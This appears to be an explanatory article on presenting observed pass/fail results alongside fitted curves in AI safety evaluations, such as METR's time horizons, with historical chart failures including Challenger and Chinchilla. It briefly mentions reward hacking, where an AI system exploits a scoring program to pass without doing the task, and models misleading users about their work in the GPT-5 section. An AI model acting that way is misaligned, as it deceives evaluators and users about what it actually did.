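# Showing observed results alongside fitted models in AI safety reports

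## What are observed results and fitted models, and why show both?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, things that could contribute to harm, such as breaking into a computer network or carrying out long research projects without supervision. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests and publish reports on them. The evidence behind a report is usually a long list of attempts, each marked pass or fail, but most readers see a single number. To get that number, the evaluators choose a mathematical form, such as a curve or a straight line, and adjust it to lie as close as possible to the marked attempts. The marked attempts are the observed results, and the adjusted curve or line is a fitted model.

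A well-known number of this kind is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit research group. It is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI system succeeds half the time. People now cite METR's chart of these horizons against release dates in newspaper columns and political arguments about the pace of AI. Some writers liken it to the famous chart of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that better statistics could change.

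In this field, "model" can mean either a language model or an equation. Here, "AI system" means the language model or agent under test, and "fitted model" means the equation.

### From one transcript to a trend

In an invented evaluation, an AI system called B attempts six programming tasks eight times each. Skilled programmers needed 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes for these tasks, which range from a quick lookup to about two working days. Each attempt is called a run and produces a transcript, the full record of the commands B issued, the errors it received and the answer it submitted.

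A scoring program checks the answer and returns pass or fail, which discards nearly everything in the transcript. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, classifies a sample of failed runs by cause, 31 from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, a later OpenAI system. All 63 runs would get the same score in a pass or fail table, but twelve of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 failures. Half of the o1 failures came from abandoning the task too early. The o1 failures also came from harder tasks, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

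Scoring also assumes that the threshold for success is in the right place. Some of METR's tasks yield a graded score, which Kwa and colleagues converted to pass or fail using a threshold at human performance. As a result, most partial progress on the hardest tasks counted as 0.

Dividing passes by runs gives the observed success rate for each task. In practice, the eight runs at a task are unlikely to be fully independent, although they are usually assumed to be. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If the runs had been independent draws at the fitted probabilities, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. So a 50% success rate at some task length probably reflects, in large part, a mix of tasks that an AI system nearly always passes and tasks that it nearly always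 fails. Eight runs at one task then provide less information than one run at each of eight tasks.

B's results, with the fitted curve that the next step produces, look like this:

| Task length (human minutes) | Passes in 8 runs | Observed success rate | Fitted success rate | Residual (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 96.5% | +3.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 87.5% | 88.0% | −0.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 66.0% | −16.0 |
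| 64 | 4 | 50% | 34.0% | +16.0 |
| 256 | 1 | 12.5% | 12.0% | +0.5 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0% | 3.5% | −3.5 |

The fitted column comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks grow longer. Fitting sets the curve's position and steepness to make the 48 outcomes as probable as possible. On B's curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success roughly in half. Using this curve assumes that the odds fall at the same rate at every task length and depend only on human working time, though the observed results require neither assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems, calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form" and does not claim that an AI system's reasoning degrades in that way.

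The headline number is a single point on the curve. B's time horizon is 32 minutes because its curve crosses 50% there, although no task in the suite takes 32 minutes. B passed half of its runs on 16-minute tasks and half on 64-minute tasks, and those two rates alone are equally consistent with any horizon in between. The headline number also leaves out the steepness of the curve. The same curve reaches 80% at about 7.5 minutes, which may matter more to someone who wants to rely on B. The gap is similarly wide in real data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system of early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

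A further fit turns the horizons of several systems into a trend. Suppose B came out in January 2025, an earlier system A with a horizon of 8 minutes in January 2024, and a later system C with a horizon of 128 minutes in January 2026. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of six months. Each system had 48 runs, 144 in total, but B's runs don't affect the doubling time. With three evenly spaced dates, the slope of an ordinary least-squares line depends only on the first and last points, so the result would be the same whether B's horizon was 16 minutes or 64. The fit also assumes that growth is steadily exponential and that the three systems chosen are comparable.

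METR produced its published trend in the same stages. Kwa and colleagues ran 13 AI systems on 170 tasks, with about eight runs for each pairing, and found a doubling time of 212 days. METR has since enlarged the task suite and added many systems, so that value is out of date, but the steps have changed little. METR fits the success curves without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. The exponential rise in its chart is therefore an empirical finding and not a product of the curve-fitting, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it.

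### Residuals and intervals

A residual is the observed value minus the value that the fitted model gives for the same point. B's two large residuals, −16 and +16 points, arise because observed success stays at 50% from 16 to 64 minutes while the fitted curve falls from 66% to 34%. With a true success rate of 66%, the observed rate over eight independent runs typically varies by about 17 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 16-point residual. If B had made 80 independent runs per task with the same observed rates, the typical variation would be about 5 points, and the same residuals would be hard to attribute to chance. They would then count as misfit, a pattern in the residuals too systematic to be chance, which shows that the fitted model has the wrong form.

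METR's data contain a real example of such a flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the data, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, which METR's own curve does not show. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the trend chart.

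A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, built by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. B passed the 16-minute task in four of eight runs, and a standard 95% calculation gives an interval of roughly 16% to 84% for its pass rate. The interval is this wide because there were only eight runs.

A prediction interval is a range for a single new outcome, and it is wider than a confidence interval for the average. In an example from Worcester Polytechnic Institute course notes, four rats with an artificial pancreas had an average blood sugar of 199. The 95% prediction interval for a fifth rat runs from 5.6 to 392.4, while the same readings give a confidence interval for the average of roughly 112 to 286. Measuring enough rats would shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but the prediction interval would stay wide. Penn State's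 *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains that this is because individuals vary even when their average is known precisely. Similarly, a narrow confidence band around a trend across AI systems does not mean that the next system will fall inside it.

The bootstrap estimates an interval by resampling the data instead of using a formula. A computer draws eight results at random from B's eight on one task, putting each back before the next draw, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the success rate and repeats this thousands of times. For four passes in eight, the middle 95% of the resampled rates runs from 12.5% to 87.5%. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples this way, resampling first task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks, then runs, and obtained a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days for their doubling time. Every resample is fitted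 with the same kind of curve and the same kind of line, so the interval shows how much the answer would vary with similar data if the form of the fitted model is right.

### Anscombe's quartet

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets that show how much a fit can leave out. *An EDA/Graphics Example*, in NIST's statistics handbook, prints all four. Each has 11 pairs of numbers, x and y. In every set, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.5, the correlation is about 0.816, the best straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x, and the typical size of the residuals is about 1.24. Rodríguez's *The Anscombe Datasets* gives R², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, as 0.67 for all four.

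A scatter plot immediately shows that the four sets differ. The first is a loose cloud around a rising line, as one would expect from the summary, and its residuals show no pattern. The second is a smooth arch. Its residuals rise from −1.9 on the left to about +1.3 in the middle and fall back to −1.9 on the right, so a straight line is plainly the wrong form.

In the third set, ten points lie almost exactly on a line less steep than the fitted one, and an eleventh lies far above them. That point has a residual of +3.24 and pulls the fitted line towards it, so the other ten residuals fall steadily from +0.39 to −1.16 as x increases.

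In the fourth set, ten points share the value x = 8 and differ only in y, so the slope depends entirely on one point at x = 19. The fitted line passes exactly through that point because all the others share a single x value, which makes its residual zero. Someone looking for large residuals would miss the point that determines the slope, and would find it only by plotting the points against x. A trend that depends on one very early or very late AI system has the same weakness.

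Error bars do not help here, because the standard errors and confidence intervals of the slope and intercept are also identical across the four sets, as GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, notes. Those intervals measure how precisely the data determine the line, assuming a line is the right model. METR's data provide a similar example. For six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves changed the estimates substantially, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

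### The case for fitting, and for showing the data

Fitting is still useful. Eight runs at one task provide almost no information alone, but 48 runs together can locate a curve fairly well, because each task's results also inform the estimates for tasks of similar length. Fitting also allows comparison where raw averages fail. B passed 24 of its 48 runs, or 50%. If six more one-minute tasks were added and B passed every run on them, its average would rise to 75% with no change in B. The fitted horizon would move only from 32 minutes to about 36.

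A fitted model can also show things that a plain average conceals. NIST makes this case in *New Report* (February 2026), which introduces its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which are fitted models that estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. A group of AI systems averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. The fitted model showed that the systems answered any single table question more consistently than any single fallacy question, but that their results varied more from one table question to the next. NIST also found that such models often give more precise estimates of how an AI system would do on the wider population of similar questions, not just the fixed set in the benchmark. These models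 require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

Readers need the observed results to check a fitted model's assumptions, because only observations can contradict the fit. A logistic curve will give a 50% horizon whether a system's success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer, stays flat across an hour of task length, or drops abruptly. How much the wrong curve shape matters depends on the claim. On the Project Euler problems, an exponential curve and a logistic one agreed closely on the ranking of AI systems and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. A reader who wants only a ranking may therefore lose little by trusting either curve. Someone asking whether a system has passed a threshold, such as 30 minutes, has more reason to check the observed results on tasks of about that length.

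Observations can check extrapolation less than any other use of a fitted model. The invented trend predicts that AI systems in January 2028 will reach 2,048 minutes, twice the length of the longest task in the suite. No run so far could contradict that figure, and readers can see this only if the chart shows how long the longest task is.

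## When has a chart or summary hidden the evidence behind it?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold, and the air at the launch site was about 31°F. The joints on the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F, so the decision to launch relied on extrapolation. Statistics teachers have used the decision ever since to show what a plot can leave out.

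### Challenger's O-rings

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and NASA recovered the boosters from every flight but one, whose boosters sank at sea. Engineers inspected the rings from the other 23 flights for erosion, where hot gas had burned a ring, and for blow-by, where gas had got past a ring before it sealed. Seven of the 23 flights had damage in the field joints, the ones that crews assembled at the launch site.

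All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 253. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because people chose the 65°F dividing line after seeing the results.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident printed two plots of this history. The first shows only the seven flights with ring damage. Two rings were damaged at 53°F, two at 75°F, and one on each of the five flights in between, so no trend is visible. The second adds the flights without damage, nearly all of them warm, which makes the link with temperature visible. According to the Commission, the managers who discussed the launch had compared only the flights with damage.

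Tufte (1997) points out in *Visual and Statistical Thinking* that the engineers did not present the first plot on the night before launch, though many textbooks state that they did. *Case study*, a chapter in an online statistics course, is one example. Tufte attributes the plot to two members of the commission's staff, who drew it after the accident to illustrate the faulty reasoning. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, credits a table of the same seven flights to two employees of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, but agrees that it came later.

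NASA received even less evidence that night. Thiokol's engineers faxed 13 charts arguing against a launch. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F, and for four test motors fired on the ground. Both flights had blow-by. One engineer remarked that blow-by had occurred on both the hottest and the coldest motor, but Tufte notes that he was comparing only two flights. After NASA officials objected to the recommendation, Thiokol's managers reversed it, saying the evidence was inconclusive.

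The full record fits in a small table. Each flight had six main O-rings in its field joints. The fitted rates come from a logistic curve that Simonoff estimated from all 138 rings.

| Joint temperature (°F) | Flights | Damaged rings | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | none | no data | no data | 82% |
| 53 | 1 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 26% |
| 57 | 1 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 18% |
| 58 | 1 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 17% |
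| 63 | 1 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 10% |
| 66–69 | 6 | 0 of 36 | 0% | 5–7% |
| 70 | 4 | 2 of 24 | 8% | 5% |
| 72–73 | 2 | 0 of 12 | 0% | 3–4% |
| 75 | 2 | 2 of 12 | 17% | 3% |
| 76–81 | 5 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 1–2% |

*Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* finds a slight discrepancy between two textbooks' versions of these data, probably because the textbooks count slightly different things.

The fitted curve sets the logarithm of the odds of damage to 5.085 − 0.1156 × T, where T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Each extra degree lowers the odds by about 11%. At 31°F the formula gives 1.50, a probability of 82% for each ring, or about five damaged rings out of six.

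No earlier flight had tested the curve near 31°F. The coldest was at 53°F, 22 degrees warmer, and the earlier flights spanned only 28 degrees, from 53°F to 81°F. The standard errors and diagnostics that Simonoff prints imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 99% for the 82% estimate. Even that interval is valid only if the curve keeps its shape in the cold and the six rings on a flight are independent. The temperatures also aren't directly comparable, because 31°F is an air temperature and the earlier values are joint temperatures. Tufte puts Challenger's O-rings below 20°F.

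The estimate also depends on whether the analyst keeps one warm flight. In October 1985 two rings had blow-by at 75°F, where the curve gives each ring a 3% chance of damage. Simonoff treats this flight as an outlier, noting that its rings had no erosion, and shows that dropping it raises the 31°F estimate to 96%. His next fit also drops the two damaged flights at 70°F, and its coefficients give 99.7%. The three dropped flights are the only warm ones with damage, so removing them makes the curve look better but weakens the evidence that the seals could fail in any weather. The damage-only plot also left out relevant flights, in that case the ones without damage.

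A damaged ring also did not necessarily mean a lost shuttle, since all seven damaged flights had landed safely. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) found strong evidence of a temperature effect in the 23 flights, then combined it with an assessment of how damage could lead to disaster. It estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. A 13% risk of killing the crew is ample reason to wait, but it is far below the 82% that a reader might take from the damage curve.

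### Could a better plot have stopped the launch?

Tufte argues that the Challenger engineers had the right theory but failed to display it, and he calls the mismatch between their task and their charts scandalous. His own scatterplot shows all 24 flights and scores each for the severity of its damage. It also extends the temperature axis down to the forecast of 26°F to 29°F, which makes the empty space between the forecast and the coldest earlier flight easy to see. He argues that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such a plot.

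Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and colleagues (2002) reject that charge. Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, so the reply is partly a defence of his own conduct, but he also knew first-hand what data the engineers had. In September 1985 he had asked for the launch temperatures and other data, and received none of it. On the night of the discussion, the engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, so they could not have drawn Tufte's scatterplot.

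Their second objection is that Tufte measured the wrong thing. His damage score combines erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The two flights differed a great deal in how well the rings sealed. At 53°F, gas had left jet-black residue along 80 degrees of arc on one joint and 110 degrees on another. At 75°F, the residue was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. A laboratory test also suggested that rings sealed worse in the cold. Engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Robison and colleagues concede that a correlation based on two flights is weak. The engineers argued against flying a shuttle so far outside the conditions of earlier flights, and their own managers had accepted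 that argument until NASA asked them to reconsider.

A third objection is less convincing. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures on a single axis. But the Presidential Commission groups the same flights by O-ring temperature, divided at the same points, and an appendix to its report defines those temperatures as values calculated from a thermal model that uses air temperature as an input.

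The dispute undermines Tufte's verdict on the engineers but not his statistical point. Omitting the undamaged flights did hide a pattern, but the people he blames for the omission had asked for the missing numbers and been refused. It is impossible to know whether the full plot would have stopped the launch. The Presidential Commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. But flights had continued after Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the seal problem in August 1985. Someone who wanted to launch could also have cited the four test motors, whose rings had held at 47°F to 50°F. The full plot would at least have removed the argument that damage was unrelated to temperature.

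A simpler summary, the status field in NASA's database of open faults, also hid the O-ring problem. Critical open faults had to come up at the review before each flight. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring entries, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a fix. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Presidential Commission that he had made the request because he was asked to. On 23 January, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem as closed, so the status no longer reflected the O-ring damage recorded on seven flights. A NASA manager later called the entry an error, but because of it the fault did not come up at Challenger's review as an open constraint on the launch.

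### The cubic fit to Covid-19 deaths

On 5 May 2020, the White House Council of Economic Advisers posted a chart of daily Covid-19 deaths in the United States. It showed the deaths reported so far, several forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, and a dashed curve labelled "cubic fit" that fell to about zero by mid-May.

Unlike Thiokol's charts, this one included the observed results, but the problem was its curve. A cubic is an equation of the form a + bt + ct² + dt³, where t is time and the four constants are chosen to bring the curve as close as possible to the data. It can bend twice, so it can follow a rise and a levelling-off well. Beyond the last observation, the t³ term dominates and the curve goes ever more steeply up or down. Fitting the cubic to the logarithm of deaths keeps the predicted deaths above zero, but they still either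 rise explosively or fall to almost nothing. The equation includes nothing about how a virus spreads or how people respond to it.

In its post, the Council defended the curve as a "curve-fitting exercise" that summarised the observed trajectory and made irregular data easier to see. It was fair to draw a smooth line through past deaths, since reporting dropped every weekend and rebounded afterwards, but that does not explain why the line continued into future dates. A seven-day average would have removed the weekend dips and stopped at the last observation.

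The distinction mattered because officials were already using the analysis. Three days before the post, Rucker, Dawsey, Abutaleb and colleagues (2020) reported in the Washington Post's *34 Days of Pandemic* that Kevin Hassett, an adviser and former chairman of the Council, had led work on such a fit. Many White House aides had taken it to mean that deaths would peak in mid-April and then fall substantially. Hassett denied ever projecting the number of deaths. Both accounts can be true, because a line drawn past the data looks like a forecast even if its maker didn't intend one.

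In mid-May, when the curve was at zero, well over 1,000 people a day were still dying in the United States. About 70,000 people had died when the Council posted the chart, and the total passed 100,000 on 27 May.

A fuller display would have marked where the observations ended, given the equation, and set the cubic beside other curves that fit past deaths about equally well. Readers would have seen the curves agree up to 5 May and diverge soon after, which would have shown that the drop to zero came from the choice of equation. The display still could not have shown how many people would die, because that depended on how Americans behaved and what their governments did. Forecasts with a rationale could also be wrong. In early April the Washington institute, whose forecasts at least tried to account for social distancing, expected about 60,000 deaths by August, and the country passed that total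 before the end of April. A trend line through successive AI systems likewise needs a justification for the part that extends past the last system tested.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025. One slide compared how often GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI system, o3, misled users about their own work. For coding tasks, GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's was labeled 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. Peters (2025) pointed out in The Verge's *OpenAI Gets Caught Vibe Graphing* that OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%.

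The slide therefore contained two errors. The drawing contradicted its labels, since 50.0 is more than 47.4, and a careful viewer could see that from the slide alone. The label was also wrong, but viewers could learn that only from the written post. Redrawing the bar to match its label would have made things worse, because the chart would have looked consistent and viewers would have had no reason to check the wrong number.

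The wrong number also reversed the finding. At the labeled rate of 50.0%, GPT-5 would mislead users slightly more often than the system it replaced, but the correct rate of 16.5% is about a third of that system's. The bars showed the correct ranking, so the error misled only viewers who relied on the labels.

Another slide had correct labels but bars of the wrong height. It showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The bar for o3, labelled 69.1%, was as tall as the bar for the older GPT-4o, labelled 30.8%, and shorter than the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, labelled 52.8%. A viewer could still read the results from the labels.

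Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the errors in the GPT-5 launch charts a "mega chart screwup" the same day and said the charts in the written post were right. On Reddit the next day, he said that one slide had wrong bars and another had wrong numbers, and that staff had been working late and were very tired. The pattern of errors fits his account. The SWE-bench bars made GPT-5 look better than it was, but the wrong label on the deception slide made it look three times worse than OpenAI's own result, which is unlikely to have been deliberate at a product launch.

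If OpenAI had shown the counts, someone preparing the slide might have noticed that the 50.0% did not match the number of transcripts. Counts would also have shown how precise the 16.5% was, but not whether it was a good measure of deception. That depends on the tasks and on how OpenAI decided that a transcript was misleading, and checking it would require the transcripts.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

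In the fourth case, a published chart contained enough evidence for outsiders to find the mistake. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), used more than 400 training runs to study how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a language model larger and training it on more text. The paper is best known for Chinchilla, the model the team built to test their answer.

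They estimated the best division in three ways. The third used a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the language model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Of the other two terms, one shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by α, and the other shrinks as D grows, at a rate set by β. When β is smaller than α, the benefit of extra text fades more slowly than the benefit of extra size, so a developer with more computing power should put more of it into text than into size.

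Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, the best number of parameters grows as the amount of computation raised to the power 0.46. Their first two methods had given exponents of 0.50 and 0.49, which means that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling*. DeepMind had not released the data, but the paper contained a chart with a dot for each training run. The chart was stored as vector graphics, which record the exact position and colour of every shape. Each dot's position gave the run's computing power and number of parameters, which together determine the number of tokens, and its colour gave the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered about 240 usable points and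 fitted the same formula to them.

The published formula missed the recovered points in a consistent direction, with residuals that were not centred on zero. The refit raised β from 0.28 to 0.37 and E from 1.69 to 1.82, and left α almost unchanged at 0.35. The exponent for the optimal number of parameters rose to 0.51, in line with the first two methods.

The published intervals were also suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for that power. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would need more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. An interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the published one was about 35 times too narrow.

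For the computing budget DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, the original formula gives an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, trained on roughly 60 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter. DeepMind followed its other two methods and built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, so the faulty fit did not affect Chinchilla itself. It could have misled anyone who used the published formula to plan their own training.

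Borgeaud, the original paper's second author, replied publicly within days and thanked the Epoch AI group. The DeepMind team had found that its fitting program stopped too early. The program adjusts the constants step by step until the total error stops falling, but the team had scaled the errors to be so small that the remaining improvements counted as zero. The fit to every bootstrap resample had also stopped early, close to where it began, which explains why the interval was so narrow. After correcting the scale, the team reproduced the new results.

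The recovered losses were less exact than the original numbers because they were read from colours, and the chart yielded fewer points than the paper had training runs. The refit also kept the original formula, so it showed that the constants were wrong but not that the formula holds for AI systems much larger than those in the data.

### Four faults with different remedies

Plotting every observation would have helped most with Challenger, because the charts omitted the flights without damage, which were the informative ones. The surest way to catch such an omission is to compare the number of points on a chart with the number of known cases. Thiokol's charts gave temperatures for two of 24 flights, and anyone who knew the total could have asked about the others.

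The same advice would not have helped with the cubic fit, because its chart already included the deaths. The chart lacked a reason to believe the curve after the last data point. Readers of a chart like that need to know why its maker chose the equation and to see where the data stop.

OpenAI could have avoided putting a large number on a short bar in its slides by using software to draw the bars and print their labels from the same results file. This would not have required more data or a better theory. The chart would still be wrong if the file contained a wrong number, so someone also has to check the file against the original runs.

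The Chinchilla error was the hardest to see. The chart was public for two years, and many people used the formula without noticing that it missed the points. Besiroglu and colleagues found the problem only after extracting the data from the chart and refitting the formula. A data file would have saved them that work, as one did for Nguyen and Fithian when they looked for misfit in METR's curves.

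## How are pass or fail results turned into a time horizon?

METR publishes its results and its curve-fitting code, so a reader can trace a time horizon back to the runs behind it. Each step, from timing people on the tasks to fitting the curve, involves choices, and a few of them change the time horizon by a surprising amount.

### Timing people

The current suite, which METR introduced in January 2026 (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks in about 80 families. Sixty-six take people 30 seconds or less. Another 157 come from HCAST, METR's collection of longer software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems rated at eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes people about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. No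 task is longer than 30 hours.

To find these times, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times, that is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half. One of the original paper's main authors estimates in a later METR post that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

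Only successful human attempts count toward the estimate of a task's length. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. Dropping the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. Kwa and colleagues dropped them anyway because many contractors had failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on to the next task.

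Kwa and colleagues also put the contractors' own passes and failures through the time-horizon procedure. The contractors' horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, but it is still a good reason not to take a two-hour horizon to mean that a model is as good as a person who has two hours.

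The times also represent how long a task takes someone new to the project. When contractors and METR's own staff fixed the same problems in METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An AI system with a one-hour horizon might therefore fail at jobs that an experienced employee finishes in ten minutes.

For some tasks, METR has no time from a successful human attempt, so it uses an estimate. This is most common for the longest tasks, where only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

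### Running and scoring the AI system

METR connects the AI system to a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands and see the results, and tunes the setup on separate practice tasks. METR now runs the system six times on each task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task.

Staff then check whether the system had a large enough text budget and whether it cheated. An AI system can pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. The pass or fail table is closer to the evidence than the curve, but it already includes human judgements.

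Choosing a pass mark for tasks with graded scores also takes judgement. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They believe the higher figure overstates what the system can do, because on most tasks averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than reaching human-level performance half the time.

Before fitting, METR reduces the influence of large task families by giving each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. In a March 2026 post for METR on its modelling choices, Barry found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

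### The formula

For each AI system, METR assumes that the chance of success depends on task length in this way:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t / h is 1 and p is 50% for any slope. METR writes the same formula as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function.

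The values of t are fixed in advance, and the fitting program looks for the h and β that make the following sum as large as possible:

log-likelihood = sum over tasks of w × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

S is the observed success rate on a task, w is the task's weight, and ln is the natural logarithm. METR fits each AI system separately, so adding a new system does not change the older horizons.

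Examiners use a similar curve to score tests in item response theory, but they estimate each question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long humans take to complete each task. The result is therefore in minutes, but the curve cannot represent a short task that is hard for AI systems.

Once h and β are known, the length at which the predicted success rate equals q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β). For q = 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

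For a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to p = 60 / (60 + t). Predicted success is 80% at 15 minutes, 50% at one hour, 33% at two hours and 20% at four hours. With the same horizon and a slope of 2, the 80% point moves up to 30 minutes and the 20% point moves down to two hours. With a slope of 0.5, the two points are at just under four minutes and at 16 hours.

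These points can't move independently, because the curve has only two adjustable values. The METR post on limitations points out that a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system improves on very hard tasks. If the 60-minute system began to pass more long tasks, the best fit might shift to a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.7. Its 80% horizon would then drop from 15 minutes to about 12, although it had not become worse at any task.

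Something similar may have happened to Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, far above the 173 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly below the other system's 32. The post expresses a preference for a more flexible curve but gives several reasons for keeping the logistic one. The logistic curve is easy to understand and quick to compute, which matters because reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 fits. The suite also has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

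### Claude 3.7 Sonnet beside its curve

The horizons that Kwa and colleagues first gave for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, imply a slope very close to 1, so its curve is almost identical to the worked example. Here are some of its observed results beside that curve:

| Task length | Tasks | Observed success rate | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 66 | 100% | over 99% |
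| 1–2 hours | 8 | about 60% | 50% falling to 33% |
| 2–4 hours | 6 | 0% | 33% falling to 20% |
| 8 hours (RE-Bench only) | 7 | 4% | 11% |

The two middle rows come from *How to game the METR plot*, a critique published online in December 2025, and the other observed rates come from Kwa and colleagues.

Someone who saw only the observed rates would probably say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does fairly well on tasks of up to two hours and much worse on longer ones. One reader of the critique suggested defining the horizon as the start of the first group of tasks with a success rate below 50%, which here would give two hours instead of 59 minutes. The logistic curve can't drop that suddenly, so to fit the failures beyond two hours it starts falling early and is too low just before that point. The critique's author notes that the curve passes below the 95% confidence intervals for both the half-hour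 to one-hour and the one- to two-hour tasks.

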